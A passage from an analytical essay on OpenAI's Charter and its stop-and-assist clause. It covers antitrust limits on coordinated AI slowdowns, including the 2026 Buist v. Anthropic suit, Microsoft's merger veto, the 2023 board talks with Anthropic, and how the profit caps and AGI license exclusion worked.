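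The clause gives OpenAI another reason to stay near the front. In the three-team example from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader would be more careful if the second team withdrew, but not if the third did. A promise to withdraw is therefore much more useful from a lab in second place than from one far behind.

The clause requires OpenAI to stop only if someone else is ahead, so OpenAI can avoid stopping by speeding up. Speeding up also counts as keeping its commitment to technical leadership. An executive who wanted to avoid stopping could therefore do so without breaking the Charter.

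OpenAI's leaders had also used fear of a rival to seek money. In mid-2017, Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to match it, according to the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes. He promised evidence to one official but never sent it. Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way. Executives also discussed getting governments to compete to fund OpenAI. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described the aim as "a prisoner's dilemma" that would make refusing to pay seem dangerous. The executives dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting, and Brockman says he was not serious about it.

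### Why competition law treats a merger and a pact differently

Antitrust law could stop OpenAI from keeping its promise even if it wanted to. Companies planning a large merger in the United States generally have to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days, or longer if officials ask for more information. Officials consider whether the merger may substantially lessen competition, and they can sue to block it. If the merger goes through, the combined company can train its models as slowly as it likes, because a single company setting its own pace is not an agreement between competitors.

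Rivals that stay separate and agree to hold back have no comparable review to go through. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some outright, such as simple agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output, and weigh the effects of others. Safety is a weak defense even when a court weighs the effects. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem.

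Two labs might therefore be legally allowed to merge permanently but not to agree to a six-month pause. The merger would remove more competition, but officials could examine it first. They might still block it, since there are few leading AI labs and the merger would leave customers with fewer choices.

OpenAI can stop competing on its own without breaking section 1, because a company that acts alone has made no agreement. The risk begins when it stops as part of a deal with the leader. Even companies that have signed a merger agreement must keep competing until the merger closes, and lawyers call breaking this rule "gun-jumping". OpenAI would be safest if it stopped on its own and discussed help afterwards, but few investors would accept quitting the race before knowing the terms.

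A lawsuit now tests how far rivals may go in coordinating a slowdown. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, and that the slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and triple damages, and they hope to represent other paying subscribers across the country (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

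The plaintiffs treat an essay that Amodei published on 12 September as the offer. In it he urged the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

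The plaintiffs also argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan notes that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents.

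CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' principle that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This principle is close to the 1978 ruling. Their evidence of an agreement looks weaker. Someone can agree with an essay without agreeing to train more slowly, and Altman was speaking of starting work to give people confidence in the safety of frontier AI, which a company could do without slowing down. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement harmed them.

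The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down voluntarily, or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). That leaves OpenAI free to stop alone, but it would need an agreement to assist another lab. On the plaintiffs' reasoning, the clause could even be a public offer that has stood since 2018, and a leading lab that publicly accepted it would give future plaintiffs similar evidence. But under the clause only OpenAI would hold back, and the leader might improve faster with its help, so subscribers might find it harder to prove that they had received a worse product.

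In mid-November 2026 the case was still at an early stage, as a proposed class action. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October, according to Koenig (2026) in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. A federal judge then refused to separate it, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling kept SpaceXAI in the case but did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

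On 12 November, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a California state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on the state's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are endangering public health. If the nonprofits won, a court order would slow the companies down without their having to agree among themselves.

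### A worked case, from notice to signature

The following case is invented, but every delay in it comes from something OpenAI left open or from the law. In January, the head of a rival, Lab B, tells OpenAI privately that her researchers see a 60 percent chance of AGI within two years. Even this first step is unlikely, because Lab B has no duty to tell OpenAI anything and may fear that the news will make OpenAI hurry.

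OpenAI spends three months checking the claim. Its staff want to test Lab B's best model, but Lab B does not want a competitor studying it, so the two labs bring in outside evaluators, who put the chance at 55 percent. OpenAI's researchers say 40 percent, because they think the system still needs too much human help to count as AGI. If nobody has settled beforehand whose estimate counts, the process could end here.

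Suppose OpenAI's board accepts the evaluators' figure, then takes two months to decide whether Lab B is value-aligned and safety-conscious. The directors are divided because Lab B has a good safety record but has just signed a military contract. Meanwhile, OpenAI's engineers report that their next model might match Lab B's, and an executive suggests waiting for the results. Each delay sounds reasonable, but OpenAI keeps racing in the meantime.

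Negotiations take another four months. Lab B wants chips and 200 researchers. OpenAI wants a say in Lab B's safety decisions, and its investors want shares in Lab B. Any investor with a right to block the deal can hold out for more, and some of the researchers leave for other companies once the news gets out.

The two sides sign in October. If the deal is a merger and the competition review takes nine months, they have to remain competitors until the following July. If Lab B's original estimate was right and its chance of success was the same every month, it has about a 29 percent chance of having built AGI by the time they sign, and about an even chance by the time the merger closes.

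OpenAI could keep half of its promise much sooner by ending its largest training run in June, when the board accepts Lab B. But it would then have to negotiate the rest after giving up most of its bargaining power, and its investors would know that before the board voted.

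## Microsoft's power over mergers and the 2023 approach to Anthropic

Microsoft gained the power to block OpenAI's mergers with its first $1 billion investment in 2019, and Amodei thought this had gutted the Charter. In 2023, OpenAI's directors talked to Anthropic about a merger, but the talks ended almost at once.

### How $1 billion became a veto

OpenAI LP's limited partners did not run the business, but the partnership agreement required their approval for some matters, called Major Decisions. These included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Each needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much money they had contributed. The technology news site GeekWire reported these terms from a June 2019 internal OpenAI memo, which it found among documents from Musk's lawsuit.

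Microsoft's $1 billion was about 85 percent of the total, which implies a total of about $1.18 billion and less than $180 million from everyone else. Even if every other limited partner had wanted a merger, together they would have had 15 percent of the vote. To stop Microsoft from deciding alone, they would have had to invest about $820 million more while Microsoft added nothing. Microsoft also had an option to invest a second billion, which would have raised its share to about 92 percent.

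AIChief's *Musk's Lawyers' Ill-Advised Attack on Microsoft's Decision Rights*, which relays coverage by The Verge, reports testimony at the 2026 trial that Microsoft's share was above 90 percent. The two figures may refer to different dates, because Microsoft invested again in 2021 and 2023. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on deals, also testified that all the limited partners had decision rights. That is a fair description of the rule, but only Microsoft was large enough to block anything by itself.

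Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board. It could block a merger but could not propose or force one. This looks like a standard safeguard for an investor who has just put in $1 billion and does not want the managers to merge the company away soon afterward. GeekWire's account does not suggest that anyone wrote the rule with the stop-and-assist clause in mind. It also does not mention an exception for mergers made under the Charter.

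Microsoft's power over mergers is hard to reconcile with the agreement that every investor signed, which put the partnership's duty to the Charter ahead of investors' returns. That agreement helped OpenAI against an investor who complained about losing money, but it did not clearly oblige the investor to vote for a merger. The duty belonged to the partnership, and an investor whose approval a contract requires can usually consider its own interests. If OpenAI had asked for a merger under the clause and Microsoft had refused, a court might have had to decide which promise took priority.

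Microsoft would have had good reasons to refuse. In June 2019, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal. Microsoft also received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial license to OpenAI's technology, and its finance chief expected the main financial return to come from the cloud business. A merger with another lab could have moved that business to a competitor's cloud, possibly Google's. Microsoft, which held the veto, had therefore invested partly to keep up in the kind of race that the clause was meant to let OpenAI leave.

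Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval right still covered the 2025 recapitalization, so OpenAI could not reorganize without Microsoft's consent.

### Amodei's account and Altman's reply

Altman had agreed to Amodei's demand that the Microsoft deal preserve the clause, but in June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered the provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he later told The New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi. Altman denied that the provision existed when Amodei confronted him. Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually got another colleague to confirm to him that it was there.

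Altman says he does not remember this, which neither confirms nor contradicts Amodei's account. Tech Brew and thezvi do not report any reply from OpenAI itself about the provision.

The June 2019 memo confirms that Microsoft got a right to block mergers, as Amodei said, and it dates from the month in which he says he found the provision. It does not show when the provision entered the draft, who asked for it, or whether Altman knew about it when he accepted Amodei's demand. Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support his case, as GeekWire points out, so earlier drafts that might answer these questions may exist outside the exhibits.

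The evidence for the confrontation is Amodei's own account. His notes from the time are more reliable than a memory recalled seven years later, but they give only his side. The colleague who confirmed the provision could support or correct his account, but The New Yorker does not name that person in the passage.

The book *Empire of AI* (2025) adds some support. It says Amodei and Anthropic's other founders saw Altman's "lack of transparency on the Microsoft deal" as "alarming, immoral behavior", and thought he won people's agreement by telling them what they wanted to hear, which they found out too late. This closely matches the story of the provision. But it describes how Amodei's group saw Altman, and it may come from the same few people, so it is better evidence that they were angry than that Altman lied.

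A more innocent explanation is that Altman thought of the merger right as routine investor protection and did not connect it with the clause. If Amodei asked him whether Microsoft could block merge-and-assist, Altman might honestly have said no, because no provision mentioned it. This explanation is weaker if Amodei's account is complete, because Amodei says he had to bring in a colleague even after reading the text aloud. The veto was equally strong whether Altman had misled Amodei or misunderstood the contract.

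### Stopping without merging

The Charter contains much more than the clause, so "eighty per cent" is best read as a sign of how much the clause mattered to Amodei. Whether he was right about the damage depends on what OpenAI could still do.

OpenAI could still stop competing, because the Major Decisions that GeekWire lists do not include ending a training run or closing a research program. The nonprofit's board could have ordered either one. OpenAI could also have published its safety research or let its researchers go to the leading lab.

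Other kinds of help were harder. Dissolving the partnership and giving away what remained also required the limited partners' approval. Selling everything to the leading project might not have counted as a merger, but Microsoft could have argued that the sale changed the company's structure. OpenAI would probably have needed Microsoft's cooperation to lend a rival large amounts of computing power, because Microsoft had exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

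Microsoft had a veto, but it could have agreed to a merger for the right price. If it expected to earn $30 billion with OpenAI still in the race and $20 billion from its share of a merged company, it would have wanted at least $10 billion more to agree. Its price would not have reflected the benefit of a slower race to everyone else, unless Microsoft chose to count it.

By this reasoning, the veto did not affect the more useful half of the promise, to stop competing, because OpenAI could do that without asking Microsoft. In the race models, a leader can be more cautious when its nearest rival withdraws, whether or not the rival also helps.

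But a withdrawal helps only if no other company takes OpenAI's place, and Microsoft was well placed to do so because it had a license to OpenAI's technology and the money to hire its staff. In November 2023, when many employees threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary for them in about a day. Nadella later confirmed that absorbing the team would have cost about $25 billion. He said in his deposition that "the worst outcome" would have been for them to go to Microsoft's competition.

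If OpenAI had stopped training models for the sake of a safer rival, Microsoft would have had much the same reason to make its staff an offer. Some might have refused because they cared about the mission. Many others would have had no work to do at OpenAI and an offer from a well-funded lab. A merger would have dealt with this better, because it could have given the staff jobs and shares in the leading project. The veto therefore did more damage than one would expect from the list of things OpenAI could still do, though probably less than eighty percent.

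### What OpenAI's board discussed with Anthropic

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. The four directors who remained were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and within about two days they were talking to Anthropic.

During the crisis, Palazzolo reported for The Information that the board had approached Amodei about a merger in the hope of persuading him to take Altman's job. She wrote that the proposal "didn't get very far".

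In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, Sutskever described a proposal for Anthropic "to be merged with OpenAI and take over its leadership". Parts of the deposition appear on the forum LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He heard about the proposal on the Saturday or Sunday, when Toner told the other directors on a call. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, also a founder. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic was excited about it but raised practical problems. In court on 11 May 2026, he confirmed that the directors had met Anthropic about such a proposal, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*.

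He did not describe a price, how shares would be divided, or what would happen to either company's models. It seems to have been an outline that the two sides never turned into terms.

Sutskever and Toner disagree about who wanted the merger. Sutskever testified that he was "very unhappy" about the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and that Toner seemed the most supportive. But he could not definitely remember anyone arguing for it. In a social media post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, Toner replied that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support.

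Asked at the trial about Amodei as chief executive, Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, which again relays The Verge. Her testimony may be closer to Sutskever's than it looks. She may have wanted to hear the proposal without wanting to accept it, and someone who hated the idea could easily have mistaken her interest for support.

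It is also unclear whether the board or Anthropic made the first contact. Palazzolo reported that the board approached Amodei. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted Toner. Toner has denied only that she was responsible, so another director or Anthropic could have initiated it.

Sutskever was on the call with Anthropic, so he knew directly what its leaders said, but his evidence still needs some care. He was answering questions from OpenAI's lawyer, who had just asked about Toner's links to Anthropic. Toner had once had ties to Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, and in October 2023 she had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. The questions seem designed to present the merger as Toner's project. Sutskever also had a financial interest in OpenAI, which he valued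 at about $7 billion at the trial, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

McCauley's testimony helps to explain why the directors were willing to consider a merger with Anthropic. The fullest account of it here comes from Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a machine-made summary of an AOL story, so the details are less certain. According to the summary, McCauley testified that Murati had second thoughts after employees revolted, and the board, left without a willing interim chief, turned to more extreme options. On a late-night call, they discussed a merger that would have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI.

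Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Murati criticised how Altman ran the company, saying in testimony the court heard on 6 May 2026 that he had been "creating chaos". But she would not stay on as his replacement, and by Sunday the board had appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

### Why the talks ended

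Sutskever testified that Anthropic raised "practical obstacles" and the proposal went no further. He did not know what the obstacles were. Asked how long the discussions lasted, he answered "extremely briefly".

Marketing AI Institute suggests that the two companies' agreements with investors were the likely problem, which is a reasonable guess. Microsoft still had its approval right, and it was already working to help Altman. Nadella texted him on Saturday morning that he had an idea, and that evening he sent Altman the plan for the new subsidiary. Microsoft was unlikely to approve a merger that put Altman's critic in charge of its most important AI partner. Anthropic's investors included Amazon and Google, Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing, and they might have objected too.

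Other obstacles would have been nearly as serious. Employees were threatening to leave, so Anthropic might have taken over a company with few people left. The competition review would probably have taken months, and Amodei could not easily have run both companies in the meantime. OpenAI needed a chief executive within days, sooner than a merger could have provided one.

### A search for a chief executive

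Nobody seems to have invoked the stop-and-assist clause. In the published parts of his deposition, Sutskever discusses the merger without mentioning the Charter. When asked why he opposed the merger, he said, "I just didn't want to". Toner described a choice among difficult options, as one might in an emergency.

Sutskever recalled that after Altman's dismissal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Sutskever disagreed, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right. Toner's view has some basis in OpenAI's Charter, which said the mission could succeed through others. But she was talking about letting OpenAI fail, while the stop-and-assist clause is about helping a rival that is about to succeed.

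In November 2023, Anthropic did not fit the clause's description of a rival close to AGI. Its models were generally considered weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, and it had given no sign of being within two years of AGI. Under the clause, the lab that is behind stops competing and helps the one in front. The board was considering a merger in which the leaders of the smaller lab would take over the larger one, which is close to the opposite. OpenAI would not have stopped either, since the combined company would presumably have gone on building stronger models.

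The best evidence of the board's motive is the list of other people it approached. Palazzolo counted four candidates for chief executive, including Shear, former GitHub head Nat Friedman, and Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. None of these three led a rival close to AGI, so a board trying to apply the clause would have had no reason to call them. Amodei already had a company, and merging with it was a way to get him.

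Safety was probably still part of the reason the board wanted Amodei. The Information noted at the time that he made some sense as a choice, given his reasons for leaving OpenAI and the disagreements over safety before Altman's dismissal. The merger would also have put the clause's best-known advocate in charge and left one fewer lab in the race.

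## How the profit caps worked

Microsoft's investment gave it a say over OpenAI's mergers, and the profit cap limited how much Microsoft could earn on the investment. The only figure OpenAI published in 2019 was the cap for its first investors, 100 times their investment. Most of the others came out later, in the press and in documents and testimony from Musk's 2026 trial.

### Where a dollar of profit went

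An investor who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated when OpenAI announced the cap. If the investor's share of the profits would otherwise have been $1.5 billion, the extra $500 million would go to the nonprofit.

The cap set the most an investor could receive but did not guarantee any return. Before OpenAI could pay investors, it had to cover its costs, including a large cloud computing bill from Microsoft, and its board could then keep whatever was left in the business. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) quotes parts of an outline of the terms that Altman sent Musk in August 2018. In it, OpenAI warned investors that it might never make a profit, that it could reinvest all its cash in research, and that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

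When the board paid out profits, it had to follow the waterfall, the order in which holders were paid. According to *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, an analysis by the private-company research firm Sacra, the earliest investors and employees came first, up to their 100x cap, and Microsoft came next. The nonprofit received the residual, meaning whatever remained after everyone else had reached their caps.

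According to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, Microsoft's share was 75 percent of the profits until it had recovered its investment and 49 percent after that. The two accounts are only roughly consistent, because if Microsoft took 75 percent of a payment, someone else must have received the other 25 percent at the same time. Neither account is a contract, so the exact order of payments is less certain than the caps.

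### What each investor could receive

The first-round cap is the best documented of those OpenAI negotiated with its investors. According to The Next Web, a list of early investors shown at the trial includes $20 million from the University of Michigan, with a "target redemption" value of $2 billion. OpenAI's contracts used that term for the most a holder could receive. Richmond (2026), in *University of Michigan's $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion*, treats the $2 billion as the stake's current value. But it is exactly 100 times the investment, so it is probably the old cap and not a market price.

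The same list includes $50 million each from Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation, $10 million from a Y Combinator fund and $3 million from the trust of Paul Buchheit, an early Google engineer. Together with Michigan, these investors put in $133 million and could receive up to $13.3 billion.

Later caps were lower. In 2021 Altman said that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors. Microsoft's terms fit that remark. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Microsoft told its board in January 2023 that it was targeting $92 billion on investments of $13 billion, or about seven times its money. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives the same figure from Microsoft's planning documents. The multiple of seven is an average over investments made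 in 2019, 2021 and 2023, which may have had different caps.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would have had to pay all holders a total of $275 billion before there was any residual. That total included $6.08 billion for the nonprofit itself, in return for intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. Matt Levine, a Bloomberg columnist, had estimated the total at about $272 billion, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

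| Holder | Contribution | Most it could receive | Multiple | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round investor (Michigan) | $20 million | $2 billion | 100 | OpenAI's 2019 announcement; investor list shown at trial |
| New investors in 2021 | Varied | Varied | Below 10 | Altman's remark |
| Microsoft, 2019 to 2023 | $13 billion | $92 billion | About 7 | Microsoft's January 2023 memo to its board |
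| The nonprofit's own claim | Intellectual property valued at $60.8 million | $6.08 billion | 100 | Schizer's testimony on the 2023 agreement |
| All holders together, 2023 | Not stated | $275 billion | Not stated | Schizer's testimony on the 2023 agreement |

Schizer thought the nonprofit had done badly. Its claim was about 2 percent of the total, while Microsoft's was 15 times as large, and he doubted that Microsoft's contribution was 15 times more important. His comparison leaves out the residual, which was the nonprofit's main interest in the business. But if Siegler's percentages are right, OpenAI would have had to pay out about $179 billion before Microsoft reached its ceiling, and nearly $100 billion more before the nonprofit received any residual.

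### Caps that rose by 20 percent a year

The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap of 100 times would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. OpenAI had not announced the change. The trial later confirmed it for Microsoft, whose $92 billion cap was due to rise at the same rate, also from 2025, plus an adjustment for inflation, until OpenAI had paid it in full.

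A cap that rises at that rate doubles in about 3.8 years and is about 6.2 times as large after ten. Michigan's $2 billion cap would become $12.4 billion by then, and a cap of 100 times the investment would become about 620 times. Musk's lawyer pointed out at the trial that Microsoft's $92 billion cap would more than double in less than four years.

A day after OpenAI announced the partnership, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan, in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked how anyone could know that the 100x cap would not later become 1,000x. Under the 20 percent rule, the cap would have passed 1,000x in the thirteenth year without any further decision.

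A reasonable argument for OpenAI's rising cap is that it removed one source of pressure to hurry, which is some help in a race. Suppose an investor can earn 10 percent a year elsewhere and expects to reach a fixed cap of $1 billion. If the money arrives in five years, it is worth only about $620 million today, so the investor has a reason to press OpenAI to make money quickly. If the cap rises by 20 percent a year, the payment in five years is about $2.5 billion, worth about $1.5 billion today, and the investor would prefer to wait.

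But a 10 percent rise in the cap would have been enough to make this investor indifferent to waiting. Anything above that was a transfer from the nonprofit, because each increase came out of the nonprofit's residual share, as Schizer told the court.

The increases could also have put the residual out of reach. If the 20 percent annual increase applied to every holder's unpaid balance, the $275 billion would have grown by $55 billion in its first year. OpenAI would have had to pay out that much just to stop the total from rising, and its revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion. Even if it had paid out $100 billion at the end of every year, it would have finished paying in the fifth year, at a total of about $440 billion.

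### Whether the caps could bind

A cap binds when it stops someone from receiving money they would otherwise get. In 2019, OpenAI forecast that it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe, which implied that its caps would bind by a wide margin.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, took a different view. On 14 July 2019, eight days before the companies announced their deal, she wrote to Nadella, Scott and other executives that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies". She added, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to the emails GeekWire found among the court documents. She was presumably comparing the most Microsoft could earn with what most listed companies are worth. Even a cap of ten times a $1 billion investment would have been $10 billion. This was probably her honest opinion, since she was writing to colleagues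 and had no reason to belittle a limit that was generous to her own company.

OpenAI's forecast assumed that it would succeed, while Hood was measuring the cap against ordinary companies. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said that it would concentrate on developing technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". The table below uses the 2023 claims to calculate what the nonprofit would receive at different levels of success, assuming that all holders receive the same fraction of their caps when there is not enough money to pay every cap in full.

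| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's share with the 2023 caps | Nonprofit's share if the caps had first grown for ten years at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | 2% | 2% |
| $500 billion | 46% | 2% |
| $1 trillion | 73% | 2% |
| $2 trillion | 87% | 17% |
| $10 trillion | 97% | 83% |

The structure was designed for the case where OpenAI built AGI and took in trillions. The nonprofit would then receive nearly everything, provided the money came early. If OpenAI instead became a very successful ordinary company and paid out $200 billion, the nonprofit would receive almost nothing beyond its own small claim. The journalist Garrison Lovely, quoted by thezvi, used assumptions from the economist Anton Korinek to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, of which Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent.

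OpenAI's forecast also became harder to meet each time it raised money. "Orders of magnitude" means at least a hundred times. The five listed first-round investors could receive $13.3 billion in total, and a hundred times that is $1.3 trillion. By 2023 the total owed was $275 billion, and a hundred times that is $27.5 trillion, close to a year's output of the American economy. OpenAI had given new investors lower multiples, as it promised, but they invested so much more that the total owed grew about twentyfold.

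The caps could still have limited investors' returns well short of that. Khosla Ventures invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026), which gave it a stake of roughly 5 percent. If later funding rounds had not diluted that stake, it would have reached its $5 billion cap once OpenAI was worth $100 billion. If they had reduced it to 1 percent, it would have reached the cap at $500 billion, OpenAI's valuation when it removed the caps in October 2025. By March 2026, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion.

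This comparison is rough because a valuation is a guess about future profits, while the cap applies to money paid out. The $275 billion also leaves out anyone who invested after the 2023 agreement. Still, the figures suggest that Hood was right about the caps in 2019 but would have been much less right by 2025.

She also argued that Microsoft would earn far more from Azure, its cloud business, than from any capped return, and this argument did not depend on OpenAI's valuation. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft received money from OpenAI through payments for Azure, a share of profits and a return on its investment, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). The cap did not limit the Azure payments. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. If Microsoft kept a fifth of that as profit, it would earn $50 billion, more than half of its $92 billion ceiling.

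Microsoft would earn this money even if OpenAI never paid out any profit, and it would earn more if OpenAI trained larger models. In terms of the two-laboratory example, the cap lowered only part of what OpenAI's largest investor stood to gain from the race.

### Why OpenAI set the caps so high

OpenAI justified capping returns at 100 times the investment as "commensurate with the risks in front of us". The investment was risky because OpenAI had no product and no plan for one, and it had told its investors that it might never pay them. Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, told Fortune that his $50 million investment in OpenAI was twice as large as any other initial investment he had made in 40 years. He sent his own investors a letter apologizing for how "foolhardy" the deal looked, which he had never done before.

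Suppose an investor either reaches the cap or loses everything. To break even on average, the investor needs a 1 percent chance of success with a cap of 100 times the investment, 5 percent with a cap of 20 times, and 10 percent with a cap of 10 times. TechCrunch argued at the time that a limit of 10 or 20 times might have achieved many of the same goals, but this would have been true only if investors thought OpenAI had a much better chance than an outsider would have guessed in 2019. Investors could also have put their money into other start-ups with no cap.

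Irpan defended the new structure on similar grounds, arguing that if AGI came soon, OpenAI would need the money to have any influence over what happened. Altman gave Musk the same reason in October 2022, texting that OpenAI "saw no alternative" given the capital it needed and its wish to give AGI to humanity.

OpenAI described its first investors as "mission-aligned", which weakens this defense. Hoffman invested through a charitable foundation, and investors like him might have accepted a cap of 20 times their investment. Khosla and the University of Michigan were investing on behalf of others, so they had less freedom to be generous. OpenAI may have needed the higher cap to attract them and then found it awkward to offer the other investors a lower one.

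The argument from risk is weaker for Microsoft's last investment, in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already the fastest-growing consumer application in history. But when Musk's lawyer wrote down the $92 billion in court and said "Not bad", Nadella told him to write "zero" or "negative" as well. He has a point, since the two companies had begun negotiating the previous summer, before ChatGPT existed. With its return capped at seven times the investment, Microsoft needed about a 14 percent chance of reaching the cap to break even, and it also got OpenAI's technology and the Azure business.

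The defense does not cover the 20 percent rule. Khosla and Michigan had already taken their risk in the first round, so raising their caps in 2023 brought in no new money from them and rewarded them only for what they had already agreed to do. OpenAI may have needed their cooperation for the Microsoft deal, or it may have wanted the same terms for everyone, but it has not publicly given either reason.

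### The AGI exclusion in Microsoft's license

Separately from the profit cap, the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology. Without that exclusion, Microsoft could have sold OpenAI's most powerful technology itself and kept the proceeds, and a cap on investment returns would have meant little.

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced how OpenAI described this exclusion over the years. In July 2019 OpenAI said it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The Charter's definition of AGI was the only public one, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. Once the board declared AGI, Microsoft would lose access to later models but still receive its capped return. The nonprofit would control the technology and any profits beyond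 the caps.

This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. Billions of dollars would have been at stake, and the Charter's definition of AGI would not have helped settle the dispute, for the same reasons it is hard to apply to the stop-and-assist clause.

The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted a financial test for AGI in 2023. Under the test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The Information put that sum at about $100 billion, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

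The test is easier to apply than the Charter's definition, but it measures how much a system can earn instead of what work it can do. A chatbot business that could earn $20 billion a year for five years would arguably pass, even if its systems needed constant human help. A system that could do most human work might fail if competition kept its price low. The test also protected Microsoft, since OpenAI could not end Microsoft's access until it had the means to pay its early investors in full. But $100 billion is well below the $275 billion owed to all holders, so Microsoft could have lost its access long before the nonprofit received any residual.

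Reports from the trial disagree about whether the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft access to AGI. Luciano-Adams writes that Musk's lawyer described Microsoft's expanded access as including AGI. Piedmont Exedra reports that the initial agreements gave Microsoft no interest in the technology after AGI and that the 2025 restructuring added it. The second version is more likely because it fits GeekWire's account of the earlier terms, and because the companies would have had little reason to define AGI in 2023 if reaching it changed nothing. The lawyer may have been describing access to research on the way to AGI.

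In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft took the final decision on whether AGI had been reached away from OpenAI's board. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Much less now depended on the outcome, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 either way. OpenAI explained at the time that a verified declaration would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights. According to Fortune (2025), it would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it had not changed.

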